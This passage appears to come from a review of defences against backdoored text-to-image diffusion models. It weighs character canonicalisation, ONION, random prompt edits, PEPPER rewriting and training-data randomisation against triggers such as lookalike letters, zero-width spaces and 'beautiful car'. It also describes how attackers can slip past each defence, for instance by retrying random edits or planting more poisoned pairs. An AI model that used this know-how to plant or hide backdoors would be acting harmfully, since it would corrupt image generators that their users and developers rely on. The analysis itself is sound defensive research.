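Let $c$ be the canonicalisation procedure. A prompt $x$ with trigger $t$ now reaches the model as $c(x \oplus t)$, and the defence succeeds if this string no longer contains $t$. The best outcome is

$$c(x \oplus t) = c(x)$$

because the model then receives the same text with or without the trigger and, from the same starting noise, produces the same image. The backdoor is still in the weights, but the trigger cannot reach it. A Cyrillic "o" in "dog" and a zero-width space anywhere in an English prompt both allow this outcome.

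For the ordinary-word trigger, the result is

$$c(\text{"beautiful car"}) = \text{"beautiful car"}$$

The phrase contains no unusual characters, capitals or spelling mistakes, so it is already canonical and the defence leaves it unchanged. A larger table of lookalike characters would not help, because any useful procedure must leave some normal English text unchanged, and an attacker can pick a trigger from that text.

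Canonicalisation can even make such a backdoor activate more often, because it turns "Beautiful Car", "beautiful car" with a Cyrillic "a" and, with spelling correction, "beautful car" into the trigger phrase "beautiful car". CLIP's tokeniser already ignores capitals, so lowercasing the prompt makes no difference, but correcting the misspelling does. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a model backdoored with "beautiful car" drew a car correctly when the prompt contained "beautful car", whereas a spelling corrector would have restored the trigger. A defender who uses both spelling correction and deliberate misspelling has to apply the correction first.

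### Spelling correction

The character steps also leave rare-token triggers in place. Zhai and colleagues put three backdoors into one model, triggered by "alz", "zshq" and "sks", which succeeded on 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9% of prompts respectively. Each backdoor had a different target, so these rates do not show which string makes the best trigger.

A spelling corrector looks up each word in a dictionary and replaces an unknown one with a common word that differs by only a letter or two. For "sks", the candidates include "sky" and "ski". Either replacement would remove the trigger but might add something to the picture that the user did not want. "Zshq" has no close neighbour in English, so the corrector would leave it unchanged. Deleting all unknown words would remove both triggers, but also many names and personalisation identifiers. A service could exempt the identifiers of files it trusts,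 but it could not list every name.

### Deleting improbable words

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021 for text classifiers, judges words by how well they fit the sentence instead of looking them up in a dictionary. It uses a language model to compute the perplexity of the text, which is high when the words are hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

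Here $p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the language model gives to word $i$ after the words before it. ONION removes one word at a time from the original prompt $x$ and computes the change in perplexity:

$$\Delta_i = \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i) - \text{PPL}(x)$$

A large negative value means the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. ONION deletes the word if $\Delta_i$ is at or below a threshold called the bar, which usually lies between −100 and 0. ONION deletes more words when the bar is closer to 0.

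Suppose "a cf dog on a bench" has a perplexity of 500, and removing "cf" lowers it to 90. The change is −410, so ONION deletes "cf" at a threshold of −100, −50 or 0. Now suppose "a dog on a velvet bench" has a perplexity of 140, and removing "velvet" lowers it to 70. The change is −70, so ONION keeps "velvet" at a threshold of −100 but deletes it at −50 or 0, even though the user probably wanted a velvet bench. People often ask for unusual combinations in image prompts, so an improbable word is weak evidence of an attack.

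Zhai and colleagues tested ONION on their own attack, using the backdoor that stamps a small landscape picture on the corner of the image. They processed all prompts with ONION before the model received them, then measured the ASR on triggered prompts and the FID on ordinary ones:

| Setting | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| ONION, bar −100 | 82.2% | 14.56 |
| ONION, bar −50 | 65.7% | 17.69 |
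| ONION, bar 0 | 17.8% | 18.86 |

At the most sensitive setting, the ASR was still 17.8%, and the FID was about 45% higher than without the defence. The classifier that judged the images was more than 95% accurate at detecting the patch, so false alarms can explain only part of that ASR. Moving the threshold from −100 to the intermediate setting of −50 raised the FID by 3.13 and lowered the ASR by only 16.5 points, so ONION was removing many useful words while missing most of the triggers. Zhai and colleagues concluded that ONION could not both stop their attack and preserve the model's usefulness.

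This is strong evidence against using ONION on zero-width spaces, but it is little evidence about canonicalisation as a whole. The trigger was U+200B, which a simple filter can always delete. This should reduce the ASR to the classifier's false-alarm rate. The FID should stay at about 13.00, because ordinary captions rarely contain the character.

The test did not include an ordinary-word trigger either. Whether ONION would remove one depends on the context. Chew and colleagues reproduced a VillanDiffusion backdoor with the trigger "latte coffee" at the end of captions describing people's faces. A language model might assign the phrase a low probability there. But ONION tests one word at a time, and deleting either word may not lower the perplexity much because the other still does not fit. "Beautiful car" would be harder to detect because it fits naturally into prompts about cars. With a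 threshold of 0, ONION might delete "beautiful" and disable the trigger by chance, but it would also delete the word from many harmless prompts.

### The cost for other scripts, accents and emoji

Canonicalising characters barely affects plain English prompts, but it may worsen pictures for users of other languages. For example, if a filter replaces every Cyrillic letter that looks like a lowercase Latin one, the Russian phrase "роса на траве" ("dew on the grass") becomes "poca нa тpaвe", which is not valid text in any language.

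A defender can avoid most of this damage by changing only words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium lists the scripts that use each character, and counts a string as mixed if no script is common to all its characters. The word "dog" with a Cyrillic "o" is mixed, so the filter would replace that letter with its Latin lookalike. The letters of "роса" are all Cyrillic, so the filter would leave the word unchanged.

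This rule misses some substitutions because the resulting words don't mix scripts. An attacker can write a whole word in Cyrillic lookalikes, as in the Consortium's example "scope", or replace the one-letter word "a". Comparing each word with the rest of the prompt would catch both, but it would also change some Russian names in English prompts. Some ordinary words do mix scripts, such as "Uターン", the Japanese for "U-turn", which combines a Latin letter with Japanese characters, so a service should not reject every prompt that fails the test.

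Invisible characters sometimes carry meaning as well. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) changes a word's meaning from "names of" to "a letter". The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D) to display correctly. The small software library disarm nevertheless deletes both characters by default, along with the zero-width space, according to its documentation, *Text Cleaning*. The Consortium recommends allowing joiners only between letters whose appearance they normally affect. A filter that follows this rule would keep them in Persian words and delete them from English ones.

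Emoji rely on invisible characters too. The flag of Wales is a black flag followed by a series of invisible tag characters, so a filter that deletes the tags leaves a plain black flag. ftfy keeps them for this reason. But an attacker can use tags as triggers if a filter keeps them everywhere, so the filter should accept them only in valid emoji sequences.

Removing accents is the most harmful of the character-level changes because it merges real words. In Portuguese, "avó" means grandmother and "avô" means grandfather, but without accents both become "avo". A defender should therefore remove accents only with a specific reason to suspect an accented trigger. NFKC does less damage, but it would change "a blackboard with E=mc²" to "a blackboard with E=mc2", and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text.

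### Cleaning prompts and cleaning captions

A prompt filter has to process every prompt for as long as the backdoored model is in use. If a service adds its own style words to the user's text, the filter should run after the two are joined, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised. Anyone who runs a copy of the weights without the filter can still activate the backdoor.

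Developers who train on outside data can also canonicalise the captions beforehand. Suppose an attacker has captioned some pictures of birds "A dog on a bench", with a Cyrillic "o" in "dog". If the developer restores the Latin letter, the model cannot learn to associate the trigger with birds. However, the captions now describe birds as dogs in ordinary English. In a large collection with thousands of correct dog captions, these errors may have little effect. But if 50 of the 200 dog captions in a fine-tuning set were altered, a quarter of the examples would be wrong, and the model might start drawing birds when users ask for dogs.

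When canonicalisation finds a lookalike letter inside an English word in a caption, it is safer to remove the whole image–caption pair or have someone check it. Treating prompts this strictly would be unreasonable, because a user may have pasted the letter by accident.

Standard cleaning tools do not necessarily check for lookalike characters. NVIDIA's *modifiers.unicode_reformatter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, wraps ftfy and applies no normalisation form by default. Turning on NFC or NFKC would make the captions more consistent but leave the Cyrillic "o" in place, so a developer has to add the lookalike check separately.

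Prompts still need the lookalike mapping after the developer has cleaned the captions, because a single non-Latin character can bias the images of an unpoisoned model. Struppek and colleagues based their attack on this earlier finding. Cleaning captions, like cleaning prompts, doesn't catch triggers that are ordinary words. For example, a picture of a Chow Chow captioned "beautiful car" passes every character and spelling check.

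## Perturbing or rewriting the prompt at generation time

Canonicalisation leaves "beautiful car" unchanged because the phrase is already in standard form, whereas perturbation changes the prompt whether or not anything looks wrong with it. Perturbation relies on the backdoor needing a nearly exact trigger and on the model still being able to draw the right picture from a prompt with a missing letter or a substituted word. The defender does not need to know the trigger.

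### A pipeline of small random edits

In 2024 Chew and colleagues placed three kinds of edit between the user and the text encoder:

1. Lookalike replacement restores Latin letters, as in canonicalisation.
2. Word replacement swaps words for synonyms or translates some of them, so that "white cat" might become "white gato".
3. Random character edits insert or delete letters, which can turn "beautiful car" into "beautful car".

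The program picks synonyms by the distance between word vectors, with an upper limit on that distance to keep the new word close in meaning. It does not change the same word twice or replace common function words such as "the". Another setting fixes the share of words to change.

Chew and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and Textual Inversion, using two triggers for each. The Rickrolling triggers were two characters that look like "o", one Oriya (U+0B20) and one Armenian (U+0585). The VillanDiffusion triggers produced a fixed picture of a cat, and the Textual Inversion triggers produced a Chow Chow. They used a CLIP model to check whether each image showed the target, and computed FID using 3,000 trigger-free captions of celebrity faces.

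| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | U+0B20 | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| Rickrolling | U+0585 | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

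The two Rickrolling results provide little evidence about random edits, since the lookalike mapping alone can remove both characters. The "beautiful car" result is more informative, because that trigger consists of ordinary words and fails completely after a few typing errors. It probably fails because this attack depends on the exact phrase. Chen and Zhu also found that a Textual Inversion backdoor barely disturbed prompts without the trigger, even those about its target, whereas retraining the encoder did disturb such prompts.

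"Latte coffee" still worked more than a quarter of the time, although Chew and colleagues let the program edit every word and lifted the limit on changes of meaning. For a user who types the phrase innocently, a fall from 99% to 28% is a real improvement. An attacker who types it on purpose can simply try again, because the edits are random. If each attempt has an independent 28% chance of success, ten attempts give

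$$1 - (1-0.28)^{10} \approx 0.96$$

The settings also differed from attack to attack. Chew and colleagues used synonym replacement only against "mignneko", for instance, and used translation against none of the six triggers. A defender who does not know which attack a model contains cannot choose settings this way. The researchers thought one set of settings could work for all attacks but left finding it to later research.

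### Why a small edit can be enough

Chew and colleagues offer two explanations for why editing the prompt can defeat a backdoor, one for attacks on the text side and one for attacks on the denoiser. For the text side, they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Before the attack, "beautiful car" lay close to variants such as "beautiful automobile". Afterwards it lay next to "chow chow", while the variants had not moved. An edit therefore replaces the poisoned phrase with a variant that keeps its original meaning.

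The plot fits the result for "beautiful car", but a two-dimensional projection distorts distances, so the plot cannot show how far an edit has to move the prompt. It fits Rickrolling less well, because the trigger character was not close to its Latin replacement even before the attack. Replacing the character works simply because the attacker did not poison the Latin letter.

VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the trigger's embedding stays the same. For this backdoor, Chew and colleagues examined cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. With the trigger present, the other words' maps had the same layout as the trigger's. After the edits, each word again had its own map. Zhai and colleagues had seen a related pattern in their dog-to-cat backdoor, where the trigger's attention fell on features that distinguish a cat from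 a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

This describes the effect better than it explains it. The attention maps match whatever the model is drawing, whether that is the backdoor target or the requested scene. They confirm that the edited trigger no longer controls the image, but they don't show why misspelling "latte coffee" disables the trigger in 72% of cases and not in the other 28%.

### What the edits do to innocent prompts

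Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline independently, with the same settings for every attack. They used lookalike replacement, synonyms and random character edits, and altered every word. The ASR fell from 97.25% to 0% for Rickrolling and from 99.5% to 28% for VillanDiffusion. For their own attack, whose trigger is a sentence structure, it fell from 97.5% to 35.5%.

After the edits, pictures for ordinary prompts had lost most of their connection with the request. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, dropped from 23.41 to 13.27. A similar score from another image–text model, BLIP, dropped from 60.84 to 3.26. As a rough guide to the CLIP scale, Chen and colleagues' clean model scored 9.63 when they compared its pictures with a description of an unrelated scene.

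Zhang and colleagues had an interest in showing that defences against their attack are impractical, and altering every word is a harsh setting. Chew and colleagues altered only half the words for Rickrolling, but they needed to alter every word for the "latte coffee" backdoor. A defender with an unknown model would have to allow for a backdoor of that kind.

The 35.5% for the structural trigger is probably due to synonyms and misspellings leaving the words in their original order, which preserves much of the sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues had trained their model to behave normally when words were reordered, added or removed. In their sample images, "His dog in the yard barked at the man" produced the target, but reordered versions did not. Reordering the sentence might therefore defeat this trigger with less damage than misspelling every word, though it would do nothing about "beautiful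 car".

### Backdoors that cover synonyms

In *PEPPER*, a later paper by the same group, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem. They tested an EvilEdit backdoor that makes the model draw a zebra when the prompt says "beautiful cat". When they changed the phrase to "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat), the model still drew a zebra. Neither original word was left, so the backdoor must have responded to something close to the meaning of the phrase.

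"Pretty neko" is a single example. *Nightshade* (2023), in which Shan and colleagues first described their data-poisoning attack, is the best source for measurements of how far a backdoor can spread. They examined whether a user could avoid the effects of a poisoned "dog" concept by typing "big puppy" instead, by poisoning one concept in SDXL and testing 2,000 concepts at various distances from it in the text embedding space.

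| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | ASR, 100 poisoned images | ASR, 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The nearest concepts are typically synonyms or close relatives, such as "puppy", "hound" and "husky" for "dog", and the attack worked on them almost as well as on the original word. Using more poisoned images widened the affected region, and tripling their number raised the ASR from 22% to 55% between distances 6 and 9.

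These figures come from an attack that corrupts a whole subject through its training images, so they do not apply directly to EvilEdit, and even less to Textual Inversion. They do show that replacing a poisoned word with a synonym can be almost useless. They also show why the success of "beautful car" is a poor guide to other ordinary-word triggers, since it depended on the attack being confined to one exact phrase.

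### PEPPER: different words for a similar picture

PEPPER rewrites the prompt to move it out of the poisoned region, replacing words with others that differ in meaning but produce similar-looking images. A latte, for example, becomes a "beige beverage". Chew and colleagues adapted the idea from research on evading image generators' safety filters, where attackers had asked for watermelon juice to get something that looks like blood.

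The defence instructs a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, to replace the words in each prompt with visual equivalents and to lengthen the sentence slightly with small details that do not change the scene. The image generator then receives only the rewritten prompt. For example, "A photo of beautiful car" became a request for a "stunning metallic chariot" gleaming on a city street. Because the rewritten prompt is an ordinary caption, a defender can also pass it to another defence.

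Chew and colleagues compared PEPPER with simpler kinds of rewriting on an EvilEdit backdoor whose trigger was "mb pen", and used CLIP and GPT-4o as judges.

| Change to the prompt | ASR, CLIP | ASR, GPT-4o | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.05 |
| Synonyms for 10% of words | 100% | 100% | 21.95 |
| Synonyms for 50% of words | 100% | 100% | 36.57 |
| Synonyms for all words | 100% | 100% | 48.61 |
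| Paraphrase by a language model | 100% | 99% | 11.19 |
| The 2024 pipeline | 63% | 32% | 85.11 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 37.95 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the pictures or weakened the backdoor. PEPPER removed the backdoor but made FID considerably worse. The synonym program may have had no replacement for "mb", which is half the trigger, because it is not an English word. If "mb" survived every edit, the failure of synonyms shows the limits of that program as much as the breadth of the backdoor.

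The two judges' figures for the 2024 pipeline differ widely, at 63% and 32%. Chew and colleagues checked both judges against three human annotators and found at least 98.5% agreement, but they used PEPPER's images, most of which show no target and are therefore easy to agree on. Images from badly misspelt prompts are probably harder to judge.

Some of PEPPER's published rewrites use plain synonyms, although the method calls for distant visual equivalents. GPT-4.1 replaced "beautiful cat" with "elegant feline" and, in one prompt, "beautiful car" with "stylish shiny automobile". PEPPER's success may therefore come partly from the added detail or from breaking up the exact phrase, but Chew and colleagues did not report a test that separates these effects.

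Rare tokens cause a different problem, because the language model can misinterpret them. When the trigger "sks" came at the end of a caption about skiers, the model dropped it, as a defender would want. But when the whole prompt was "a photo of sks", the model interpreted "sks" as the rifle of that name and rewrote the prompt to ask for a collection of guns on a workbench with boxes of ammunition. This rewrite would avoid the attacker's target, but it would also fail to produce the right image for someone using "sks" as the identifier of their own dog.

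### Why the FID figures disagree

Differences in the captions explain much of why the pipeline had an FID of 85.11 on "mb pen" but lowered the FID for all six triggers in the 2024 results. The 2024 captions described faces. The model can still draw a realistic face from a description with a few misspelt words, and any realistic face is close to a reference set of faces. The "mb pen" test used short prompts with a single subject, so one wrong letter could turn "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car", as Chew and colleagues point out.

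The settings also differed, since the 2024 tests used a separate set for each attack. FID also tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images. In the *Nightshade* experiments, a model that produced only random noise scored 49.4. The pipeline's score of 85.11 is higher, but that does not mean its pictures were worse than noise.

The comparison is fair within the "mb pen" table, where the pipeline did much more damage than PEPPER. The 2024 figures are hard to use even by themselves. Misspelling a caption should not improve the picture, so a falling FID suggests that the measure missed the harm. FID does not measure whether an image matches the prompt, so a sharp photograph of a pan can score well even when the user asked for something else. The CLIP and BLIP scores that Zhang and colleagues reported are better suited to measuring this harm.

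### Short and long prompts

PEPPER adds detail because Chew and colleagues had noticed that many backdoors weaken in long prompts. Their short prompts were "a photo of" followed by the trigger. Their long prompts used 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. In the published examples, the trigger follows the caption, as in "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car". The table gives the ASR measured with CLIP.

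| Attack | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | U+0B20 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | U+0585 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
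| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Without any defence, EvilEdit always succeeded on short prompts but almost never on long ones. Its long-prompt results are therefore not evidence that PEPPER works, and a study that tested only long prompts could make any defence against EvilEdit look perfect. The short-prompt tests are more informative, and PEPPER did well on them except against "latte coffee", which it did not weaken at all, and "beautiful cat", which still worked about a third of the time.

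Chew and colleagues explain the effect of length by competition for attention. The cross-attention weights at each image position add up to 1, so if the $M$ tokens of a prompt get equal shares, the trigger's weight is

$$A_{i,\text{trigger}} = \frac{1}{M}$$

where $i$ is the image position. A trigger that makes up one token in five would get 0.2, and one token in twenty-five would get 0.04.

This argument needs some care because Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to the same length, so $M$ does not change when the user writes more. The number of tokens that describe the picture can change, and Chew and colleagues do refer to "effective" competing tokens. Tokens also don't get equal shares in practice, especially if an attacker has trained the model to respond to one of them.

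The two tests differed in the trigger's role in the sentence as well as in prompt length. "Beautiful car" is the subject of the short prompt, but an incidental detail in the one about the man with his phone. *Nightshade* tested 20 elaborate prompts of more than 30 words each, with the poisoned concept as the subject, and the attack still succeeded over 80% of the time. It is a different attack, so the comparison is not exact, but the result suggests that the trigger's role matters at least as much as the number of words around it. If so, adding detail will protect users least when the trigger names the thing they want to see.

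A service can do the rewriting with a small open language model that it runs itself, instead of a large commercial one. With one such model, Qwen3-8B, the ASR on long prompts was 74% for "latte coffee" and at most 24% for the other triggers. All these results come from PEPPER's developers. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new detector with four earlier defences, not including PEPPER.

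### Why "latte coffee" survives

In one long prompt, PEPPER replaced "latte coffee" with "cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage". The new phrase describes the drink faithfully in almost entirely different words, but substitutions of this kind still left the attack success rate at 81%. Chew and colleagues observe that attacks on the denoiser often capture a wide range of meanings around the trigger.

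The way VillanDiffusion models learn may be part of the reason. In the 2024 tests, the training captions described faces and would rarely have mentioned drinks, so the model had little chance to learn that other drinks should not produce the target. Any description of milky coffee could therefore produce it. The language model can leave out the other two VillanDiffusion triggers, "sks" and "[V]", as meaningless, but it keeps the coffee because the user seems to have asked for it.

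The surrounding words do not stop the trigger from working either. *BlackMirror* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, used a VillanDiffusion model backdoored to produce an image of a hacker when the prompt contained the single word "latte". The model did so consistently, even when the word appeared in natural sentences about various scenes.

Random misspelling did better than PEPPER on "latte coffee" (28% against 81%), although the two tests used different captions. The encoder may no longer map the misspelled phrase to coffee, which would disable the trigger but also remove the drink from the picture. Losing the drink hardly mattered in the 2024 test, where the phrase was unrelated to the face in the picture, but it would matter to someone who wanted a picture of a latte.

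### A distance model of the dilemma

A simple model brings these results together. Let $x$ be the prompt as typed, with the trigger in it, and $x'$ the altered version. Let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between their embeddings, $r$ the radius of the poisoned region around the prompt, and $s$ the largest change that still gives the user the picture they asked for. The defence succeeds if

$$r < d(x,x') \le s$$

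A rewrite must change the prompt by more than $r$ to leave the poisoned region and by less than $s$ to preserve the request, so no rewrite can work if $r$ is at least as large as $s$.

For the Textual Inversion version of the "beautiful car" backdoor, $r$ is close to zero, so removing one letter from the prompt avoids the backdoor and still produces a car. In *Nightshade*, by contrast, a prompt has to move more than 9 units from the poisoned concept to escape reliably. Of the 2,000 concepts, 1,929 are that far away, but nearly all of them are different subjects. If "dog" is poisoned, rewriting it as "puppy" doesn't escape the poison, and a rewrite that moves far enough to be safe will usually no longer produce a dog.

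PEPPER's answer is to use two distances instead of one:

$$d_{\text{text}}(x,x') > r, \qquad d_{\text{image}}(x,x') \le s$$

The method uses one measure of how far apart two prompts are as text and another of how different the resulting pictures would look. It depends on finding words that are far apart as text but would produce similar pictures. "Latte" and "beige beverage" are meant to be such a pair.

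Such pairs are not always safe, because the model may have learned to associate the two expressions. For example, "Cubism" and "a painting by Picasso" share no words but call for similar pictures, so they are the sort of pair PEPPER looks for. Nightshade poisoned art styles and then tested prompts that asked for paintings by artists known for those styles, without naming the style. With 200 poisoned images per style, the attack succeeded on 91% to 96% of these prompts, depending on the model.

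A single radius is also too simple, since the poisoned region may extend further in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues compared incomplete versions of their butterfly scene with the full trigger. On SDXL, prompts without the cat and prompts with a different animal both had an average CLIP similarity of 0.91, but those without the cat activated the backdoor almost five times as often. The direction of a change evidently matters as well as its size, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which directions are safe.

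Rewriting would probably work poorly against that attack. Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor using sentences such as "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly", and GPT-4.1 also replaced "cat" with "feline". They did not test PEPPER or the 2024 pipeline, but their tests with incomplete scenes show that a prompt has to lose the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard to avoid triggering the backdoor, and the user asked for all of these.

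The attacker can partly control $r$, because training the model to ignore incomplete versions of the scene shrinks the region. Chen and colleagues found that too much of this training weakened the attack, lowering the ASR to 73% at one setting on SDXL. Using less of this training makes the backdoor harder to escape by rewriting the prompt, but also easier for users to discover by accident.

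## Randomising captions and images during training

A developer who is still training on outside data can try to keep a backdoor from forming, whereas rewriting prompts can only avoid triggering one that already exists. The trigger and target have to appear together repeatedly in training for the model to learn the backdoor, and random changes to the data make this rarer. The developer does not know which caption-image pairs are poisoned, so has to alter the whole dataset, including the pairs that teach the model what ordinary words mean.

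### Operations on captions and images

Normal training already includes a mild form of randomisation. As Zhai and colleagues describe, developers blank some captions at random so that the model also learns to generate without a prompt, which guidance requires. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, tested stronger operations, in an attempt to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing its training pictures:

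1. Recaptioning: BLIP writes 20 new captions for each picture, and training draws at random from these and the original.
2. Caption replacement: a random sequence of words takes the place of the caption.
3. Word replacement: a random word replaces a word of the caption, or joins the caption at a random place.
4. Word repetition: a word from the caption appears a second time somewhere else.
5. Embedding noise: the training code adds a little Gaussian noise to the caption's embeddings.

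Other researchers also delete words, swap their order or substitute synonyms. Of these operations, only recaptioning uses the image. If an attacker has captioned a photo of a Chow Chow "a beautiful car", BLIP will probably generate a caption about a dog, which removes the trigger and makes the caption match the image.

Embedding noise leaves the trigger in the caption and can hide it only if the noise is about as large as the change the trigger makes to the embedding. Even then, the target pictures stay in the training set, and the model has to associate them with something. The target might then appear without the trigger, as it did when Chou and colleagues used a trigger that hardly changed the embedding.

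A developer can crop, flip, recolour or blur the training images, or have another model redraw them, as *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023) does. When the trigger is in the prompt, the training image contains only the backdoor's target. Random cropping may therefore weaken a backdoor that adds a patch to the corner of the image, but if the target is a Chow Chow, the dog is still recognisable after cropping or blurring.

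### How many poisoned pairs survive

Suppose an attacker plants $N$ poisoned pairs, and each alteration leaves the trigger intact with probability $s$. The expected number of intact pairs is then

$$N_{\text{intact}} = sN$$

If the training code replaces each word with probability $q$, a trigger inside one word survives with $s = 1-q$, and a two-word phrase with $s = (1-q)^2$. For a random draw from the original caption and 20 new ones,

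$$s = \frac{1 + 20r}{21}$$

where $r$ is the probability that the captioning model writes the trigger itself. For the Cyrillic "o" in "dog", $r$ is zero, because the captioner uses ordinary Latin letters. For "beautiful car", it depends on the picture. A captioner will hardly ever write the phrase for a picture of a dog, but it might for a real car with a small patch in the corner. The table assumes that it does so 30% of the time, and gives the number of intact pairs out of 1,000.

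| Operation | Cyrillic "o" in "dog" | "beautiful car", picture of a dog | "beautiful car", picture of a car with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank 10% of captions | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Replace 10% of words | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Replace 40% of captions | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Draw from the original and 20 new captions | 48 | 48 | 333 |
| Use only new captions | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Word replacement breaks the two-word trigger phrase slightly more often than the single-letter trigger, because changing either word is enough. Recaptioning is much more effective against both, except when the trigger describes the picture reasonably well.

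If the training code randomises a pair again each time it comes up, $s$ is the share of viewings in which a poisoned pair appears intact, and most poisoned pairs will still appear intact at least once. Over $T$ passes through the data, the probability of this for any one pair is $1-(1-s)^T$, which is 96% for $s = 1/21$ and 64 passes. This could matter for models that learn a backdoor quickly. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) reports that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough to poison CLIP.

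Even 48 intact pairs may be too many. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on three million pairs and reached an ASR of 99.9% with 1,500 poisoned pairs and 95.3% with 75. Diluting 1,500 pairs by a factor of 21 would leave about 71. Their triggers were in the images and their model was an encoder, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a generator, but the results show that a backdoor can be almost as strong with 95% less poison.

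For generators, *Nightshade* reports success with 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled pairs, or with fewer than 100 pairs if the attacker optimises the images. An attacker who expects dilution can compensate by planting $1/s$ times as many pairs. With $s = 1/21$, 1,000 mislabelled pairs become 21,000, which is 0.0035% of a collection of 600 million. The optimised images still look like what their captions describe, so a captioner would probably write the poisoned word again, leaving the poison undiluted. The object version of BadT2I used at most 500 pictures, but its attacker also controlled the training.

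### Reworded captions that still teach the target

The calculation treats every altered pair as harmless. This is reasonable for recaptioning, but not for operations that change the words and keep a mismatched picture. Suppose the attacker has captioned a picture of a Chow Chow "a beautiful car by the sea", and synonym replacement changes the caption to "a lovely automobile by the sea". Training on this pair no longer teaches the model the exact trigger, but it does teach the model that a lovely automobile looks like a Chow Chow.

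If the altered captions spread evenly over $m$ variants, each variant receives

$$\frac{(1-s)N}{m}$$

poisoned pairs. With 1,000 pairs, $s = 0.2$ and eight variants, 200 pairs still contain the original phrase and each variant gets 100. The variants have similar embeddings, so their effects should add up. The poison for the exact phrase falls by 80%, but all 1,000 pairs still connect the idea of an attractive car with a dog. Randomisation may therefore turn a narrow ordinary-word backdoor into one that also responds to synonyms. Deleting words could have a similar effect, because "a car by the sea" with the same picture poisons the word "car" by itself. As with cleaned captions, the correct examples in a large collection may outweigh this.

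This side effect is an inference that seems not to have been tested in a generator. The semantic attack of Chen and colleagues supports it indirectly. At each training step, the attack deliberately draws one of several phrasings of the same scene, some in the passive voice and some with substituted words, and ties it to the same target. A defender who randomises captions would do this by accident. But Chen and colleagues worked directly on the cross-attention weights and used no mislabelled pictures, so their success does not show how strongly randomised captions would spread a backdoor.

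The closest test was on text classifiers. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *NCL*, had a language model write three paraphrases of every sentence in a poisoned training set and trained a classifier on the originals and paraphrases together. They then added, separately and together, a step that corrects suspicious labels and a contrastive loss that pulls a sentence's embedding towards those of its paraphrases.

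| Training method | ASR, word trigger | ASR, writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 90.1% |
| Paraphrases with the poisoned labels kept | 100% | 89.1% |
| Paraphrases and label correction | 69.9% | 87.0% |
| Paraphrases and contrastive loss | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| All three | 48.3% | 70.5% |

Paraphrasing alone had almost no effect. The researchers did not test whether synonyms of the trigger had also begun to activate the backdoor.

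The label correction trains a model on the poisoned data and uses it to label the three paraphrases. Where a paraphrase has broken the trigger, the backdoored model tends to give the correct label. The majority vote of the three paraphrases then replaces the old label. This procedure found 83% of the poisoned labels for the word trigger but only 33% for a sentence-structure trigger, which paraphrases evidently preserve more often. In a text-to-image dataset, the image takes the place of the label, so the equivalent step is to check whether the image still fits the caption.

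### Caption randomisation in Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues tested caption randomisation in a generator as a defence against copying training images rather than against backdoors. They fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 image–caption pairs and measured the similarity between each generated image and its closest training image. Their score is the 95th percentile of these similarities, and values above 0.5 suggest that the model has copied at least part of a training image. They also applied some of the caption randomisation methods to prompts at generation time.

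| Operation | Similarity, applied in training | Similarity, applied to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| Recaptioning | 0.420 | not applicable |
| Embedding noise | 0.560 | 0.615 |
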